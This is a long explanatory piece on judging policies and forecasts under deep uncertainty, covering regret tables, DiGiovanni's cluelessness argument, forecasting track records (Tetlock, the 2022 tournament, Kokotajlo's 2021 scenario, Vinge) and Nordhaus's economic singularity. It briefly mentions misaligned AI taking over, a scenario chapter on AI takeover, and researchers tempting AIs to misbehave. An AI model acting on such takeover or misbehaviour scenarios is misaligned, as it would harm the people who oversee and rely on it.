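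One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result that any policy on the list would have achieved in the same future. Suppose that there are three policies and three futures, and that higher scores are better. The table gives each policy's score, with its regret in brackets:

| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
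| A | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| B | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 |
| C | 1 (9) | 3 (3) | 9 (0) | 9 |

In future 1, for example, A scores 10 and B scores 7, so the regret from choosing B is 3 points. B is the choice because its largest regret across the three futures is smaller than that of any other policy, although it is the best policy in only one of them.

People can bring in probabilities at the end, once they know what depends on them. Someone who considers futures 2 and 3 equally likely should expect A to do better than B on average only if they give future 1 more than a 60 percent chance. People who could not agree on a probability for future 1 may well agree that it is below 60 percent, and then they don't need to argue about the exact figure.

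The main objection is that the result depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a fourth, in which A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores 12. In that future the regrets are 10 for A, 12 for B and none for C. The largest regrets across all four futures are then 10 for A, 12 for B and 9 for C, so the choice switches from B to C.

The choice also depends on the list of policies, which is harder to defend. Suppose someone proposes a policy D that scores −5, 0 and 16 in the original three futures. Its largest regret is 15, so nobody would choose it. But its 16 points in future 3 raise B's regret there to 11, while C's largest regret stays at 9. C is now the choice, even though the scores of B and C have not changed.

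Robust decision making reduces the first problem by testing far more futures than a committee could imagine, including those in which the favoured policy is most likely to fail. The RAND group's main example concerned economic growth and pollution over a century. Every fixed policy they tried did badly in some futures. They did better with a policy that set near-term targets and relaxed them if they proved too expensive. But the computer can vary only the factors that people have put into its model.

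### The argument from unawareness

In a series of essays in 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni turned this gap into an argument against a whole way of choosing. His target was impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best for everyone affected, however far away they are in space or time. He restated the argument in June 2026 in *Cluelessness*. In slightly simpler words it is:

1. To justify preferring act A to act B on impartial altruistic grounds, people need to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh up all the consequences, would judge A to be better.
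2. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they cannot say how their idealised selves would compare A and B.
3. People do understand the consequences of every act, across the whole future, that coarsely.
4. So nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any act to any other.

DiGiovanni distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty. A person rolling a die knows the six possible results, but an altruist has only a rough idea of some possible futures ("misaligned AI takes over") and no idea of others. Somebody who had never heard that a powerful AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend could reasonably favour building superintelligence quickly to prevent other disasters. Learning of that possibility could change their mind. DiGiovanni points out that altruists have discovered several such considerations and probably haven't found them all.

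He therefore compares acts by a range of values rather than a single number. Suppose that, depending on how someone fills in the gaps, act A comes out anywhere from 50 points worse than act B to 80 points better. If A improves by one point, the range becomes 49 worse to 81 better, so A could still be either worse or better than B. If the two had been exactly tied, the extra point would have made A better. DiGiovanni thinks it is arbitrary to pick one number from the range without a good reason.

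DiGiovanni's argument applies fully only to people who want to know which policy is best for everyone who will ever live. He doesn't conclude that nothing people do matters, since honesty, compassion and concern for particular people can still guide them. He also exempts everyday decisions. Someone about to eat a sandwich roughly understands digestion and has eaten many sandwiches before, so they don't need to worry about consequences they haven't imagined. A city planning flood defences for the next fifty years is in a similar but less certain position, and can reasonably use robust decision making.

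### Replies

Three years earlier, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2022) had argued for a more hopeful view in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*. Chess players cannot foresee how a game will unfold, yet they know that it's bad to lose pieces for no reason. Politicians, athletes and engineers likewise find good strategies for events they can't predict. Vinding granted that uncertainty about strategy grows as aims become broader, but thought it would probably remain smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. In many video games, he noted, the best strategy would still be to gather resources and learn more even if the game were enormously larger. He recommended that people who want to reduce suffering build up their movement, spread concern about suffering and promote cooperation.

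Vinding's chess analogy disproves the general rule that uncertainty about outcomes makes all strategies equally uncertain, but it doesn't show that strategies for the far future are like strategies for chess. Chess players know what counts as winning and can learn from millions of finished games. Nobody has a record of finished civilisations from which to learn whether more cooperation or more resources led to a better universe. Resources can also end up with people who use them badly.

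A common reply to DiGiovanni is that the good and bad consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out on average, so people can act on those they know. He answers that not knowing whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. He argues that discovering a new consequence should change what people expect of the others, so they can no longer expect the rest to cancel out. One commenter replied that people should then simply adjust their estimates. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests adjustments in several directions and leaves it unclear which should outweigh the others. If he is right, assuming a perfect balance is a strong claim that needs evidence.

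f he is right, assuming a perfect balance is itself a strong claim that needs evidence.

Other critics ask where the threshold lies. According to *Cluelessness*, a critic named Ngo objected that ordinary decisions also have unimagined consequences, yet people manage to make them. DiGiovanni replied that understanding is too coarse when the verdict changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay of August 2026, accepts that there may be such a threshold but finds it unclear where it lies. It objects only to the most radical reading of the argument, on which nobody is ever justified, even in contrived cases. This objection is fair, because a conclusion about "any act" requires that understanding be too coarse for every pair of acts.

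Unawareness may also be partly measurable. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats it as a shortage of thinking time, where people know the relevant facts but haven't worked out everything that follows from them. In this model, people can estimate how much they are missing and use that to decide how long to keep thinking. The model fits some cases well, such as the no-cloning theorem, which followed from long-known facts, but it fits less well when nobody has discovered the missing fact.

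*Unintended Consequences* (2026) formally models an agent who allows for such discoveries. She can't say what might make her abandon her present view of the world, but she gives some probability to finding an outcome that isn't on her list, and factors this in when she values her options. So a person can plan for surprises without being able to name them. But to compare two policies, she also needs some idea of how good or bad the surprises would be, and DiGiovanni says people lack this when they consider the whole future.

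In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that first prize went to Elliott Thornley for an argument about choosing at random. Suppose, for example, that there are two defensible ways of filling in the gaps. Option A scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 4 on both. None of the three beats another on both, but tossing a coin between A and B scores an average of 5 on each, which beats C's 4. So even someone who can't compare A with B has a reason to reject C.

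If people can identify real cases like this, the claim that no preference is ever justified is false. One judge called the argument "really neat" but doubted how much it helps in practice. An act can be best on one way of filling in the gaps and terrible on another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be best on one view but worse on another than leaving to campaign for a pause.

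Vinding shared second prize for proposing that preferences should come in degrees. He objected to the rule that A is better than B only if it comes out ahead on every defensible view, because a single dissenting view can then overrule all the rest. One of his formulas takes the midpoint of each act's range of values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of half the width of each range. If A's value lies between −1 and 99 and doing nothing is worth exactly 0, the degree of preference for A is

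(49 − 0)/(50 + 0) = 0.98

where 1 would be full preference. Under the stricter rule there would be no verdict at all. A judge replied that in practice the ends of such ranges are "hopelessly fuzzy", so people may not be able to say even to what degree they prefer A. The formula can also reverse its ranking when the same further consequences are added to both acts, which is a serious fault in a measure of which act is better.

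The essay that shared second prize with Vinding's compares acts by their effects on each individual. Under this approach, one act is preferable to another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone, leaving aside people for whom nobody can tell which act is better. This could favour giving a child a malaria net even if nobody knows the net's effects on the distant future. A judge worried that giving the net might still be identifiably good for some future people and bad for others, which would bring back the original difficulty.

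The three judges, including DiGiovanni, reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is not independent evidence that the argument is sound, but none of the winning replies reliably ranks policies by their effects on the whole future. The replies do give some reason to doubt the claim that no act is ever preferable to any other.

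Some critics think the argument makes no practical difference. If it is wrong, they say, people should follow their best guess, and if it is right, no other act is better, so they lose nothing by following the guess anyway. DiGiovanni answers that if the argument is right, the guess has no impartial justification, while other values, such as keeping promises, still apply and may give people reason to do something else. He also thinks researchers can build on the argument. They could test forecasting methods both in fields where people have often discovered considerations that overturned their conclusions and in fields where this has seldom happened, to see which methods perform best as such discoveries become more frequent.

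## How well forecasts of distant and unusual futures have done

Testing a forecasting method requires old forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and few good ones look far ahead. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for a study of forecasts of ten years or more but found its results hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives vague wording as one reason, since it can make it impossible to tell whether a forecast came true. A forecast can be scored properly only if it specifies an event, a date and a probability.

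### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecaster's probability for an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance that two countries will sign a treaty this year. If they sign it, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If they don't, it is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A person who says 50 percent every time always scores 0.25.

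The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who says f will score on average

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when f equals p, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The second term reflects chance, and even a perfect forecaster cannot eliminate it. It is tiny for very unlikely events, so a low score may only mean the questions were easy. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a simple baseline, such as always predicting no change.

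### Forecasts up to 25 years old

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known work of this kind. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades, mostly for the next one, three or five years. The specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and also to beat a rule that things will change as often as they usually do. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the common summary that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The book's data also could not show whether forecasting is futile beyond five years.

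A small side project did have such data. Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both times he asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about secessions and border changes. He chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of being right. Over 25 years the answer was yes for 12 percent of the nuclear questions and 23 percent of the border questions.

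The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three horizons. "Specialists" are people who had worked on the subject in question. The last column gives the score from assigning every question the same probability, equal to the overall rate of change.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

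Both specialists and non-specialists beat the baseline on both subjects, even though the baseline used the actual rate of change, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. Special knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists, so they were not just predicting it more often. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

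In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues use a second measure, which is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the change happened than to one where it didn't. On nuclear questions 25 years ahead, specialists did this 97 percent of the time and the others 89 percent. On borders, the figure was only 86 percent even at five years. One commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for specialists to know things that a well-informed outsider doesn't.

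The evidence is thin. All the nuclear successes concern three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), only 15 of the forecasters were specialists on the subject, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues warn that their questions were easy and the period was calm. They were also surprised to find anything worth writing up, so a failure might not have been published. But the study is enough to refute the claim that nobody can say anything useful about world politics 25 years ahead.

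It also showed a problem with scoring forecasts of rare disasters. In 1997, specialists gave a 5 percent chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Had it happened, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 to 0.73. When a catastrophe doesn't happen, the people who thought it less likely score better, whether or not they had good reason to think so. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which is −ln(f) if the event happens, where f is the forecast probability. If a war breaks out, the penalty on this scale is 4.6 for a forecast of 1 percent and 2.3 for a forecast of 10 percent, whereas the Brier scores are closer, at 0.98 and 0.81.

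### The 2022 tournament and the 2026 survey

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on the threats, and others were superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished a year in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them.

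Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
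| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Because the event happened, a forecast of 2.3 percent earns a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6 percent earns 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 earned by a forecast of 50 percent. One such miss proves little, because about one in 43 events that deserve a 2.3 percent chance will happen. Four misses in the same direction are harder to excuse, though they are not independent, since all four resulted from the same progress in language models.

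Forecasters instead overestimated progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines actually removed 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, predicting that nothing will change and predicting that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that both rules were helped by the choice of questions,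 many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly.

Forecasters' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. We therefore can't yet use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range warnings to believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel on AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as affordable AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100. The median date, if it happens, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among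 superforecasters.

Nobody can score those dates yet, but one forecast in the same survey soon looked too low. The panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluators at METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. Forecast dates for general intelligence also shift a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that the well-known AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

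### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo had earned attention with a different kind of forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a scenario that described the future of AI year by year. He took each year as given before writing the next, and he fully expected the world to diverge from the scenario quickly.

The table draws on three assessments of the essay. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scores the claims for 2022 to 2024. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions. For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo himself.

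| Year in the essay | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that people enjoy | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right, or very close |
| 2024 | Nobody trains substantially bigger models | Disputed. Companies did train some bigger ones |
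| 2024 | America and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but American controls began in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong. The shortage got worse |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and the growth of chatbots slows | Wrong according to the 2025 grading, though one reader thought it exactly right |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | It came in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
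| 2025 | Letting models work for longer matters more than making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | Training on games turns chatbots into agents | Wrong. Companies used mathematics, coding and web research |
| 2025 | Researchers tempt AIs to misbehave, and people disagree about the results | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low. The number is over a billion |
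| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | Wrong. It costs too much and would earn too little |
| 2026 | Chatbots speak of their own feelings and grievances | Partly right. Some companies have dropped flat denials, but others present their AI as a tool |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda transforms politics, and the internet splits into four ideological territories | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can tell |

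The 2025 grading covered 35 claims about the first three years. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that were completely right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 50 percent for 2023 and 44 percent for 2024. The claims averaged 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 in an earlier study, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average. One person did the 2025 grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

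A list of hits and misses also leaves out developments the forecaster never mentioned. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that AIs asked for new ideas about AI safety in 2025 would produce mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage". He wrote a good deal about chatbots and propaganda in 2026, but he didn't mention mathematics, and few readers in 2021 would have objected to the omission. In the real 2026, a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

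Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was once a technology existed. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several such programs can check one another's work. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

### Vinge's signs

Vinge also predicted in 1998 what people would see on the way to a singularity. The sign he discussed at greatest length was a shift to non-deterministic, biology-like methods in the most powerful systems. This has happened. The most powerful AI systems are neural networks, which get their abilities from training that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Their answers can vary from one run to the next. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic called a paper about one of their models *On the Biology of a Large Language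 Model*.

Vinge was too early, since his "ten or fifteen years" ended in 2013, when neural networks had only just begun to win image-recognition contests. Most of the software that runs banks and airlines is also still conventional code, even where AI now helps to write it. His rival law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", has some support, since scores on many tests have risen by roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in computing. Vinge had expected such a law to bring failure and stagnation, but companies responded by buying far more hardware and finding more efficient methods.

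Vinge's next sign was that the best research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and business people. The evidence is mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still places in the future the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each, which no company would do if AI could replace them. Mathematics is further along, because one person with an AI can now settle questions that the whole profession had failed to answer.

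He also named true, persistent technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving to new sectors. AI has taken over some people's work, but no large economy has yet had a lasting rise in unemployment that economists attribute mainly to AI. It would take years to show that such a rise was persistent. One of the tournament's questions, on the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work, will have an answer in 2030.

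So one sign has clearly appeared, one has appeared in places and one has not appeared. We can't calculate a Brier score for Vinge because he attached no probabilities to the signs, and he dated only the first. The signs were useful because people in 1998 could use them to decide what to watch. With the first, Vinge identified the right development when most programmers would have predicted better engineering.

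### What people foresaw and what they missed

Forecasters did well on things that change slowly, such as the number of nuclear powers, and on the next uses of existing technologies. They did worse on events that depend on a few leaders' decisions, such as wars over borders, and they tended to expect too much of new factories and machines. Vinge also expected too much in 1998, when he thought the world was entering an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, so easy to install that people would abandon their old investments. AI instead depends on chip factories that take years to build.

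Kokotajlo rejects the idea that, as a general rule, advances in software exceed expectations while physical changes fall short of them. He told Collier that chip factories were one mistake among many predictions, that he had never promised robots everywhere, and that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society.

Earlier models of AI progress are also hard to fit to the rule. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed forecasts by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. He found that they had come close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, and so had more or less foreseen the giant data centres. Their large error was about algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30 percent a year but which improved by 200 percent. Over five years, the expected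 rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the actual rate by 243, so one wrong growth rate can make a forecast far too low even when most of the model is right.

Some people overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2 percent, though models had nearly reached 75 by November 2026. Another person wrongly predicted that within six months there would be a model as good as GPT-4 that learned continuously from experience. Enthusiasts tended to predict advances too early and tournament forecasters too late, so averaging the two groups' forecasts might have been more accurate than relying on either.

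Trend lines worked over three years in the tournament, but they may not work over longer periods. The population formula of 1960 also fitted its trend very well until people began to have fewer children.

Nobody knows whether the best human forecasters are close to the limit of what anyone could predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that AI forecasters, which have nearly caught up with them, will soon provide a test. If AI forecasters level off slightly above the best humans, the remaining uncertainty is probably inherent in the world. If they keep improving, much of what seemed unpredictable was only difficult to predict.

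### Two objections

Kokotajlo's essay probably owes part of its reputation to selection, since people remember the forecasts that came true. If fifty people had each written a different story in 2021, one would probably look prophetic by now. Still, luck alone is unlikely to have produced so many correct details about one technology. Kokotajlo anticipated a similar objection and challenged anyone who later criticised his accuracy to produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from 2021. That is a fair reply to critics who claim to have known better, but it doesn't rule out selection. Only a list of forecasts fixed beforehand and graded in full can do so. The State of AI Report (2026), which grades all its own forecasts each year, counted 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses among its ten from 2025. The tournament also scored every question that had an answer, and nobody did especially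 well.

The other objection is that nobody has ever scored a forecast about life after superintelligence. This is true, and a record of forecasts about elections, weapons or chatbots can't make up for it. Kokotajlo's essay ends before AI takes over. He later explained in a comment that the takeover happens in his unfinished chapter for 2027, and that he had found this part difficult and confusing to write. He told Collier that *AI 2027*, the scenario he and others published in 2025, looks fewer years ahead than the earlier essay but would probably be harder to get right, because it covers more technological revolutions, including an intelligence explosion.

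The lack of a track record doesn't support Vinge either, since nobody has seen a forecast about that world fail. Some of the 1998 statements are definite enough to score one day, such as Benford's and Vinge's on whether advanced minds would keep depending on the rest of humanity.

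## How to tell whether a speculative concept is still useful

Nobody can yet score forecasts about a world with superhuman minds, but people can already examine the concepts those forecasts use. Philosophers and modellers have suggested several tests for these concepts. A concept that passes may still describe something that never happens, but people could at least find out whether it does, or would learn something by trying.

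### Six tests

A concept is easier to examine if people can give up one part of it and keep the rest. Bostrom made this possible for the singularity in 1998 by separating fast growth, superintelligence and unpredictability. Similarly, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the claim that self-improving AI will quickly leave humans far behind into three parts: a quantity that grows (the general intelligence of AI systems), a claim that the growth accelerates, and a claim that this leads to a break in human history. Someone who rejects the acceleration can still ask whether slowly improving AI might cause such a break. A concept fails this test if its parts can't be separated, as when a singularity is defined as unpredictable.

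Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that the more a theory rules out, the more content it has. The doomsday formula of 1960 meets this standard easily, because it ruled out a world population as low as 7.8 billion in 2020. Hanson's summary of what Vinge meant, that big changes will come with superhumans, rules out almost nothing. Even "somebody will one day build a superhuman mind" fails, because no number of years without one would refute it. Adding a date would fix that. Popper still thought that untestable ideas could be valuable. The ancient Greeks who believed in atoms could not test their idea, but scientists found ways to do so more than two thousand years later.

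The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that a single failed prediction is seldom a good reason to drop a theory, because its supporters can often reasonably blame something else, such as a faulty instrument. In a 1970 essay, he proposed judging a theory by how it changes over time. It is progressing if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures afterwards. Newton's physics was progressing by this test, since Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return in about 1758, and it did. Lakatos's example of a degenerating theory was Marxism, whose supporters had predicted that workers in industrial countries would grow poorer. When this didn't happen, Marxists produced explanations but no successful new predictions. A writer who postpones the singularity whenever its date passes, and predicts nothing else, is also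 defending a degenerating theory.

The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a loose concept with a better one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he wrote that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful in leading to general laws, and as simple as those requirements allow. Temperature meets these criteria. It fits most of what people mean by "warm", and physicists have found many laws about it. Someone could define the singularity as the day when a single chip first performs 10²⁰ calculations a second. That definition is exact but not fruitful, because little follows from passing that number rather than another.

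Sandberg values models because "they force us to show our assumptions", and thinks this may matter more than their predictions. In Kurzweil's model, technology and knowledge speed each other up while the resources for computing grow exponentially on their own, so growth is faster than exponential but never infinite. Sandberg points out that Kurzweil gives no clear reason why the resources should not also grow with knowledge. If they do, the equations produce a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil thought infinite knowledge unlikely, but his model avoids it only by assuming that resources grow independently, which most readers would miss. Vinge's 1993 paper doesn't make its assumptions explicit enough to check in this way. It describes a feedback loop but not how strong the feedback is, which determines whether progress becomes infinite or merely fast.

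People can also test a concept by restating a claim without the word for it. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) for arguments in which the two sides may disagree only about what a term means. "The singularity is near" might become "by 2045 the world economy will double every year", which people can argue about. If it becomes only "something tremendous is coming", the original sentence made no specific claim.

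### Nordhaus makes the idea testable

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus showed how a vague idea can be made to pass more of these tests. He took the claim that AI will make economic growth keep accelerating, and derived predictions from it about statistics that the US government already publishes.

The result of his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software. Suppose the price of information capital halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 (2^1.25) times as much of it per worker, so they spend about 19 percent more on it relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only about 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls. As information capital gets cheaper, it comes to dominate the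 economy if the elasticity is above 1, but further improvements in computers eventually stop mattering if it is below 1.

Once capital does nearly all the work, output is Y = AK, where K is the amount of capital and A is its productivity, which grows at a steady rate h. If people invest a share s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate sA and output grows at the rate

h + sA

Growth keeps speeding up because A keeps rising, but output is finite on every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus instead counted the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. In his simulation, the number of workers was fixed, the elasticity was 1.25, and capital became 10 percent more productive each year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose faster and faster, even as the workers' share of income fell towards zero.

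He then listed six signs that such a singularity was approaching. A group at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, has updated the exercise. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* rates 12 indicators, some of which match the original six signs. The last column of the table gives the group's July 2026 ratings.

| Sign | American data that Nordhaus used | Present in 2015? | Rating in 2026 |
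|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% a year until 2012 | No | Not rated |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio fell in every period from 1960 to 2012 | No | Not rated |
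| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, while computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Yes | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Wages rise faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% a year until 2013 | No | Not rated |

Even the two signs that were present suggested that the singularity was far off. In the simulation, growth passed 20 percent when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent, a level it would reach around 2100 if the recent trend continued. In a later version, Nordhaus (2021) again concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson had already pointed out, in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign.

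That failure is evidence against the claim that the American economy was already accelerating. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden intelligence explosion, which might not show up in economic statistics until it had begun. Sandberg thought that historical data of this kind could probably neither support nor refute such an explosion. Critics of explication, such as the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, have objected that replacing a concept with a more exact one can change the subject. To some extent that happened here, because a singularity in Nordhaus's sense requires only cheap machines that can do people's work, not a superhuman mind.

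By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had rated two of its indicators as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The lab simulated how each indicator would vary if its trend had gone flat after 2010, then rated the evidence as mild if the real value was above 80 percent of the simulated values and strong if it was above 95 percent. If all 12 trends had gone flat, chance would produce an average of 0.6 strong ratings and 1.8 mild ones, so the lab found more of both than expected. But the indicators overlap, and a trend that began long before modern AI counts as evidence if it continues, which is the case for both strong ratings. The lab itself sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

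The most important sign, faster productivity growth, is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says firms may have been shedding surplus hours left over from the last downturn, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Brynjolfsson has said that it would take several more periods of such growth to confirm a trend, and his own group's July rating was neutral.

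The Stanford researchers also dropped one of Nordhaus's signs, that capital would grow much faster than output. They think the opposite could eventually happen, because each machine might produce more and more. If they had counted both outcomes as confirmation, they would have been absorbing failures in the way Lakatos described.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's "Transformation Tracker" has what appears to be an earlier version, titled "Takeoff Tracker". The lab gave 11 of the 12 indicators the same rating in both versions, so the tracker's claims pass the test of whether they can be made without the word "takeoff".

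### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

A precise claim is also easier to attack. Thorstad can say exactly where he thinks the case for an intelligence explosion goes wrong, partly because Bostrom had put the idea into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort a given improvement takes. Suppose the system does its own research, so the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence increases at a rate proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², which is the equation behind the doomsday formula. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear. Bostrom's example assumes that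 recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt such growth:

1. It is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
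3. One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a program's running time shrinks to nothing, the program still runs only ten times as fast.
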